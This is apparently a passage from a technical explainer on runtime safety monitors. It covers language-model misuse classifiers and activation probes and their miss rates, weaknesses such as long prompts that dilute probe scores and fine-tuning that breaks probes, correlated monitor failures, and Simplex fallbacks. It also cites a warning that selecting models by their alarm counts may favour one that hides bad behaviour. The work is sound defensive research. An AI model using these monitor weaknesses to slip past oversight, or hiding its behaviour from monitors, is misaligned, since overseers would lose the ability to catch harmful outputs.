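This probability is 5% at u = 26%. With the usual 95% confidence, the team can therefore claim only that the monitor misses fewer than 26% of failures. The table gives the corresponding limits for other results.

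| Failures in the test | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The same runs give a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If 20 of the 990 safe runs cause an alarm, the observed rate is 2.0% and the upper limit is 2.9%.

To show a miss rate below 1%, the team would need to test the monitor on 299 failures without a miss, which would take about 30,000 runs at the same failure rate. If the team uses six of its ten failures for training, only four remain for testing (the first row of the table). Splitting each failed run into hundreds of time steps doesn't help, because the steps before a crash are not independent. Even the cart task in *SMARLA*, with 215 unsafe runs, would leave only 43 for testing if the designer held back a fifth of them. Catching all 43 would give an upper limit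 of 6.7% on the miss rate.

A team can produce more failures by injecting faults, as Cao and colleagues did with the robot arm. They ran each of their six faults 30 times. Repeated runs provide a good deal of information about the injected fault, but very little about faults that nobody thought to inject.

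## How well do neural networks monitor language models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its designers can rarely say what its support is. The training text is vast and often unpublished. Even if it were published, a check for exact matches would reject almost every long prompt, because almost all of them are new. If only ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ plausible texts of 100 tokens, and a training collection of ten trillion tokens could contain at most about 10¹³ of them. The formal definition of support would exclude almost nothing, because it includes any text that the training source could produce, however improbable, and people could write almost anything on the internet.

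Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to harm. A request for help with a chemical weapon can be in ordinary English and on a subject that textbooks cover, while a harmless question about last week's football may concern events that aren't in the training text. Monitors for language models are therefore trained to detect specific harms or failures. Like the crash predictors for cars and robots, they learn from labelled examples with and without the harm or failure.

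### A separate classifier

One design uses a second language model to classify the monitored model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers on each topic, and the team translated and paraphrased these to produce more examples. They also added harmless text, to reduce false alarms, and computer-generated attack prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards.

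One classifier gives a single verdict on the whole prompt. Another checks the reply, which is harder because users see the reply while the model is still writing it. After each token t, this classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

loss = Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ) + λ · (loss for predicting the next token)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when pₜ is close to y and grows without limit as pₜ approaches the wrong label. The last term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. At runtime, the system stops the reply as soon as pₜ passes a threshold.

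The team tested the system on attack prompts about chemical weapons that they had kept out of training. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. On ordinary traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

Separate checks of prompt and reply can miss harm that depends on both. "Heat it gently for two hours" might belong to a recipe or to instructions for making a poison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model had to process every reply.

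### A probe on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's own activations as its input, much as the activation monitors for image networks do. If hₜ is the vector of activations at token t, a linear probe computes

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = wᵀhₜ + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is Bishop's two-class formula with a vector of activations in place of the single number x. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the monitored model.

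The labels cause a difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Standard training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging zₜ over the last 16 tokens and weighting each token's loss by

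weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is that average. If z̄ is −4 at one token and 2 at another, the weights are 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. At runtime they use a running average, which needs only one stored number:

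new average = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · old average

A probe needs very little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model with 27 billion weights, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which needs about 54 billion arithmetic operations per token. A probe on all the layers adds about 377,000 operations per token, or 0.0007%, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights adds 8 billion, or 15%.

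Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers, slightly more than against the classifier. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

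### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier monitor

Designers can combine the two by running a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on exchanges that the cheap one flags. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share r of exchanges goes on to the expensive one, then

average cost = c₁ + r · c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first version, both monitors were separate classifiers, with c₁ about a third of c₂ and r about 10%. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 43% of c₂, mostly from the first classifier, which had to process every exchange. Their final version starts with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the second monitor. That reduces the average to about 5.5% of c₂, roughly an eighth of the first version's.

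A false alarm from the first monitor only uses some extra computing time, but the second monitor never checks the exchanges that the first one misses. If the first monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges, the combined system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second monitor is. This is a reason to set the first monitor's threshold low, even if it then raises many false alarms.

When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers, so combining the scores improved detection. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last column counts serious weaknesses, meaning attack methods that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

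| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

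The cost saving is large and well supported, but the security gain is less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the monitor ran alongside the live service. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, it is the share of all queries refused. Some of those refused may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries that were harmless but refused. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% of 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about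 32%. Two of the other systems refused fewer queries than the final one. These rates don't measure how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

### Conversations unlike the training examples

A monitor's training examples are often artificial, so its results on real conversations matter more. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

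The test data came from six other collections, including medical records, posts about mental health and requests to software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across these collections. Medium-sized language models used as monitors did about as well, but needed roughly a million times as much compute.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only 1 in 100 were, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be real, which is acceptable for a filter but not for a monitor that blocks users. Real conversations may also be harder to classify, because McKenzie and colleagues removed those whose stakes were ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, so a probe could score well partly by predicting GPT-4o's labels, although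 people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

Single words caused some false alarms. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting to the training data improved detection, and with more, the probes outperformed the best language model that worked from instructions alone. The language models didn't receive the same extra training, so it isn't clear which approach would benefit more from it.

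### Long prompts

Prompt length was a bigger obstacle than subject matter. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the tests included very long prompts that were mainly computer code. The harmless prompts in this group averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

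| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens equally | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
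| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails because it dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 ordinary tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with only ordinary tokens. Taking the highest single score avoids this, but any token can then cause a false alarm, so false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm, and the chances were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one 59% of the time.

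The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. Its score is

highest value over t of (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ)

where each sum covers the 10 tokens ending at t, vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. A short request can fill such a window, and one odd token has less influence. The simpler weighted average had a slightly lower overall error (2.38%, compared with 2.64%) when its training included long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

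The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. The second figure partly reflects a choice by Kramár and colleagues, whose formula for setting the threshold gave false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as much weight as false alarms on security questions. A monitor with a low average refusal rate can therefore refuse people who work in the monitored field much more often.

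They also tested a staged system with two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, accept the prompt.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, flag the prompt.
- If it lies between them, let a language model decide.

Unlike Anthropic's design, this avoids running the language model on clear alarms as well as on clearly harmless prompts. The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The lower cost is more certain than the lower error, because the error bars are wide and the researchers used the test results to choose the plotted operating points.

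### Updates to the monitored model

Developers can keep the same text classifier when they update the monitored model, though the replies it checks may change. A probe, however, is trained on the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how updates affect probes on two small open models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. He trained linear probes for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes.

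Some updates used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples by adding small trained matrices to the existing weights. In the table, a large drop is a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's AUROC, and a probe is unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes with a large drop | Unusable probes |
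|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same, with the matrices merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of the probes for requests that should be refused. AUROC understates the damage at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of these requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

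Fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant information without destroying it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes probably failed because the direction that separates the two classes had changed, as it had when Lee and Kang's linear detectors failed on withheld datasets.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activation vectors h and h′, and fits a map A so that Ah′ is close to h. The old probe then scores the mapped activations:

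p = σ(wᵀAh′ + b)

Duan tried this in 216 cases, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. Success only required recovering at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but the measured recovery was better than that. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair failed, as it should, when he fitted the map to mismatched pairs of texts.

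The repair requires the developer to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of texts. The developer also has to recheck the alarm threshold, because raising every score by the same amount changes the number of alarms at a fixed threshold but not the AUROC. Duan's results come from small models, and the high-stakes task used artificial sentences, so the percentages may not hold for commercial systems. The results are still a good reason to retest every probe after fine-tuning.

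### What laboratories use

By September 2026, three large laboratories had reported using activation monitors on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staged system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company estimates that the system uses roughly 1% more compute. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, alongside trained refusals, other classifiers and after-the-fact checks.

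These monitors mainly check for misuse by the people who write the prompts. A model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, especially when it can run software or browse the web. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring for such behaviour whenever external users run the model with tools, which takes significant computing power. The overview also reports that Astra's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

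## What happens when the monitor and the monitored network fail together?

A monitor prevents harm only if it raises an alarm on the inputs where the monitored network fails. Those inputs may differ from the ones on which testers measured its miss rate. The remaining risk is

chance of an uncaught failure = P(network fails) × P(no alarm | network fails)

The last factor is the conditional miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines it the same way for language models, as the chance that a monitor raises no alarm on an unsafe output.

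An average miss rate can hide most of this risk. For example, a network might fail on 1 input in 1,000, and its monitor might miss an average of 10% of the failures that testers induce on randomly chosen inputs. If the monitor also missed 10% of the failures that occur in service, 1 input in 10,000 would lead to an uncaught failure. If it missed 60% of them, 6 in 10,000 would, even though the measured average was correct.

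For the runway system, we can calculate the conditional miss rate by dividing the residual hazard by the network's error rate. In Dario and colleagues' test on uncorrupted images, the ODD and OOD monitors together missed 63% of the network's errors, and all three monitors together missed 52%. Guerin and colleagues define safety gain and residual hazard for a network and its monitor as a pair, so these measurements no longer apply if either is replaced.

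### Inputs that are hard for both

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that experiments showed programs written by separate teams for the same task do not fail independently, though engineers had hoped they would fail on different inputs. If each of two programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, we can't conclude that both fail on only 1 in a million.

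The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let a(x) be the chance that the network fails on input x, and b(x) the chance that the monitor would miss that failure. Averaging over all inputs gives

chance of an uncaught failure = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b)

The covariance Cov(a, b) is positive if the monitor tends to miss failures on the same inputs that make the network fail. This table shows, with invented numbers, how fog could produce the 60% miss rate.

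| Images | Number | Network failures | Chance that the monitor misses a failure | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 15,000 | 140 | 64% | 89.6 |
| Clear | 135,000 | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| All | 150,000 | 150 | 10% averaged over images, 60% over failures | 90 |

Even a modest correlation between failures can make joint failure much more likely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two components that each fail 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.298, they fail together 1.67% of the time, or 6.7 times as often. The paper measured this correlation between steps of a language-model agent and offers the calculation as an illustration, not as a test of a system with a backup.

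When two components have the same failure rate p and their failures have correlation ρ,

chance that one fails, given that the other has failed = p + ρ(1 − p)

In the example, the monitor misses 33% of the network's failures. If engineers reduced both failure rates to 0.1% without changing the correlation, failures would be rarer, but the monitor would still miss about 30% of them.

### What the two have in common

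A network and its monitor can fail together because they were trained on the same data. If all the recordings come from dry roads, a driving network learns to brake too late for ice. A neural monitor trained on the same recordings learns to classify this braking as safe, so it raises no alarm.

A monitor that reads the network's activations also depends on the network's features. If the network produces the same activations for two inputs, as nearly happened with the cats and dogs described earlier, a monitor that reads only those activations cannot distinguish them, however much it is trained.

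The monitor and the network may also use the same sensor. If a camera freezes, both receive an old picture, which may look normal. Strong noise in the runway images made the network wrong about four times as often. It also raised the activation monitor's conditional miss rate from 80% to 94%, so the monitor became less useful as the network became less reliable. The 80% miss rate would have predicted uncaught errors on 65% of the noisy images, but the measured figure was 76.9%.

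### The monitor's own support

A neural monitor can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when it shares no training data with the monitored network. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose fingers had lost friction through wear that the camera could not detect. In one failed attempt, the risk score from a monitor with fixed weights peaked at 0.71, just below its alarm threshold of 0.73. A monitor that kept learning after deployment raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. This attempt is an example chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often such misses occur.

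The alarm threshold can also be wrong in new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) set the threshold of a learned robot monitor to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate in the test averaged 26.5% over three training runs. The monitor still ranked failures above successes fairly well, so reporting only AUROC would have hidden the problem.

If another neural network checks the monitor, that network must be checked too, because it has its own training data and its own support. If it uses the same camera images, it can't detect the worn fingers either.

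Another layer is still useful if it catches failures that the existing monitor misses. Dario and colleagues place the runway system's simple OOD monitor before the activation monitor because it rejected every image with strong noise. This arrangement gives less protection against medium frosted blur, where each monitor alone missed about 85% of the network's errors.

### How further training can make a car less safe

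Retraining the network can change the conditional miss rate even if the monitor stays the same, because the network then makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a driving network makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million kilometres. It brakes late in 90 of them, all of which the monitor catches, and swerves in the other 10, none of which the monitor catches. After retraining, it brakes late 5 times and swerves 15 times over the same distance. It now makes 80% fewer dangerous mistakes, but accidents rise from 10 to 15. A team still using the old miss rate of 10% would predict 2 accidents.

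Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained one network to drive a car and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor used LiDAR, a laser scanner that the driving network did not use. The monitor tracked obstacles with conventional software and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to one for its speed.

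Each version drove 150 routes under four traffic conditions, with four random variations of each, for 2,400 runs. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the runs with the monitor, allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, and counted how many of the original crashes it prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without the monitor. Each cell lists the second version's value first.

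| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

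With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The monitor was unchanged, but a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds it couldn't prevent.

Removing crashes could not by itself raise the number of crashes the monitor missed, so the fifth version must also have crashed in situations where the second did not. The second version may never have reached some of these situations, because each run ended at the first crash.

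Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each version made 600 runs in each traffic condition, so with twice as many vehicles, the comparison uses at most 150 uncaught crashes for the second version and 240 for the fifth. Chance could explain an 18% difference between such small numbers, but it is less likely to explain an increase under all four conditions. The drop in the share of crashes prevented is also much larger.

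The simulated car was also far less safe than any car on the road. Without the monitor, even the fifth version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic. The monitor raised false alarms at up to 1% of time steps, or about six a minute, but the experiment did not let these activate the brakes, so the monitor could not cause an accident. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment, so the effect's frequency in mature systems remains unknown.

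### Different sensors

Giving the monitor a different sensor from the network's removes one shared cause of failure. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had its own sensor and still missed 24% to 46% of crashes, depending on the version and the traffic.

Some faults affect several sensors together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns about errors in calibration, which records how the sensors' positions and angles relate to one another. Each sensor can then seem healthy while the system places an obstacle in the wrong position. Software faults can also freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. Checking each sensor separately may not reveal either problem.

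*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes an obstacle detector for freight trains with two channels that have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate. This separation supports the argument that the channels fail independently, but fog, snow or a sandstorm can still affect both cameras. The designers expect at least one channel to recognise such weather and report a fault, and they claim independence only for misses that the weather does not cause. Light fog that impaired both cameras without triggering a fault report would undermine this argument.

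### Written rules and verified monitors

A monitor based on a written rule is not trained, so it shares no training data with the network. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) derives such a monitor from a mathematical model of safe driving distances and proves properties of the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating towards the car in front, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough for the prescribed response to prevent a collision.

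But a written rule also rests on assumptions about what is normal. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. Its monitoring software had a range check that treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the check raised a false alarm. The software then reset a data connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The rule worked as written, but its designers had not allowed for a stall.

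Formal verification can show that a monitor always follows its rule. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) calls a monitor correct if it raises an alarm for every sequence of observations whose risk is too high, and for no sequence whose risk is acceptable. Its monitors are finite automata, which move between a fixed set of states as observations arrive. The risks come from a model of the system, so the proof doesn't cover hazards that the model omits, such as ice.

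Engineers could try to verify a small neural monitor in the same way. The satellite certificates described earlier show that this quickly becomes difficult, even for small networks. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network should do, which is hard to write for camera images. Verification can remove errors in the monitor's calculation, but the monitor and the monitored network can still fail together if they share sensors or assumptions.

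### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two components fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The backup is much simpler and uses no software.

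Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never fail in a dangerous way, however long it operates. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a given occasion, and p_B the chance that B is not perfect. The argument goes as follows:

- The reactor is unprotected only if A and B both fail.
- B can fail only if it is imperfect.
- In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
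- Whether B is perfect does not depend on the occasion, so for known values of p_A and p_B, a failure of A gives no information about it.

It follows that

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

A 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect (p_B) is a much stronger claim than a 1% miss rate. If a monitor has a 1% miss rate, all its misses may fall on inputs where the network fails. If p_B is 1%, then 99 out of 100 monitors produced by the same development process would never miss anything.

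In practice, the people assessing a system don't know these probabilities for certain, and evidence about A can affect their confidence in B. For example, a failure of A during testing may suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the chance of a fault common to both:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. With these values, the limit is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Reducing p_B to 1 in 10,000 would lower the limit only to about 1.01 in 100,000, so improving B further would achieve little unless the engineers also reduced the common causes.

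For a monitored system, the corresponding result is

rate of uncaught failures ≤ M + f_A × p_B

where f_A is the failure rate of the monitored component and M is the rate of failures from parts that it shares with the monitor, such as sensors. The monitor has to be very simple, and formal proof or extensive analysis should support the claim of perfection. It should also check a condition taken from the safety case, which is the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

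An incident in 2005 shows why it matters which condition a monitor checks. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but its warnings took effect only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning.

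A neural monitor can rarely meet these conditions. A single miss in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and nearly all the neural monitors described so far missed something. Conventional software doesn't automatically meet them either, as the laser-based monitor's misses show. Its braking rule might be coded perfectly, but the software also has to find the obstacle in the laser data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the condition a monitor checks may match the real danger better on some occasions than on others. That match therefore has a failure rate, and the multiplication does not apply to it.

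Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement. They call B "quasi-perfect" if its chance of failure on each occasion is at most a very small number ε. If p_B is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, then

chance that both fail ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and p_A and p_B are unchanged, the limit is about 11 in 100,000, even without common causes. Most of it comes from ε, because B's few failures might all coincide with failures of A. The relaxed version therefore helps only if ε is far below the miss rates usually measured for neural monitors.

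### Inputs that an attacker controls

Some guarantees allow for monitor errors but assume the errors occur at random at a known rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that such guarantees can fail abruptly if an attacker controls enough of the monitor's inputs. The setting is a mobile phone network, where many measurements come from users' phones. Such an attacker can make a safe state and an unsafe one produce exactly the same measurements. Any monitor that reads only those measurements has to treat both states alike, however accurately it processes the data, so it either interrupts a safe system or misses an unsafe one.

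Al-Eryani also proves that enough trustworthy measurements restore the guarantee. These measurements only need to establish whether the system is safe, which can take fewer measurements than reconstructing its full state. In the phone network, they could come from counters inside the base station that phones cannot falsify. The proof assumes that the measurements have no random noise, and with noise the guarantee is again probabilistic.

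### Retesting the pair after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers should test the network and monitor together whenever the network changes. With the monitor, the fifth version of the network averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic conditions. A calculation using the monitor's success rate with the second version would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

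The new test has to use failures of the updated network. If developers replay recorded failures of the old version, they will measure the old miss rate again. Likewise, after a language model is fine-tuned, checking that a probe still classifies a fixed set of texts correctly is useful, but it doesn't show whether the probe catches the harmful outputs the model now produces.

Developers can also weaken a monitor by using it to choose between versions of the network it monitors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that choosing the version with the fewest alarms may favour one that is better at hiding its bad behaviour. It says this effect is likely to be minor in practice, but recommends using different techniques for monitoring and training, since monitors are meant to catch what training failed to remove. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether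 training a network on its monitor's alarms would make the monitor less effective, but they did not test this.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proposes guarantees meant to hold for a whole class of controllers. At each step, a checker approves a set of actions. The checker counts as wrong if the set contains any unsafe action, even one the controller does not choose. If designers can limit the chance of this error for every controller in the class and have certified a fallback in advance, they can update the controller within that class without losing the guarantee. But a new controller may steer the system into states where the checker makes more mistakes, so testing the checker with one controller does not establish the limit for the others.

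## What can a monitor contribute to a safety case?

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can then do something safer. A safety case therefore has to cover the monitor, the fallback, and the time the fallback needs.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to connect a monitor to a fallback. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while those systems ran. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A capable controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A simpler, trusted controller is the fallback. A monitor switches between the two using a rule that engineers have to design for each use.

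Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapted the design to neural controllers. Their switching rule uses the recoverable region R, the largest set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and β(s) is the fallback's action, then R has two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
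- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The monitor checks each action a that the network proposes and switches to the fallback if

f(s, a) is outside R

Suppose the system starts inside R. An action that passes the check keeps it there. If an action fails, the monitor blocks it while the system is still inside R, and the fallback keeps the system there. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the network proposes.

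One test system was a simulated rover that had to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it needed another 0.2 metres to brake, so an alarm raised 0.2 metres from an obstacle would leave no clearance. With 0.01 metres added for parts of an obstacle that its sensors might miss, a state at top speed was recoverable only if the nearest obstacle was at least 0.41 metres away.

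Any delay in detection increases the distance needed. For the car on the dry road, if τ is the time from the first sign of trouble until full braking, the car can stop in time only if

distance to the obstacle > vτ + v²/14

At 20 metres per second, the car needs about 29 metres to stop without a delay and 49 metres with a one-second delay. The betting test that restarts every second can take almost two seconds to react, which would add nearly 40 metres. Al-Eryani also argues that in mobile networks, the reaction delay and the margin that prevents false alarms both use up the distance between normal operation and the edge of the recoverable region.

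Switching too early is also a problem, because the fallback usually performs worse. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching rules from barrier certificates. In simulations of a small power grid, its rules triggered the switch only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. This keeps the network in control for longer but leaves little room for a late or inaccurate measurement.

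### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the main controller. Phan and colleagues added a rule for switching back. The rover's network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The fallback could take over at 0.41 metres, and the gap between the two distances prevented rapid switching back and forth.

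They also retrained the network while the fallback was in control, with a large penalty for each proposed action that would have left the recoverable region. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. They then tested each version of the network without the monitor on the same 1,000 starting points:

| Updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
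|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the network may have improved less on other layouts. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this improvement, because the switching rule checks each action regardless of which network proposed it. The car monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment had no such guarantee and became less effective as the driving network changed.

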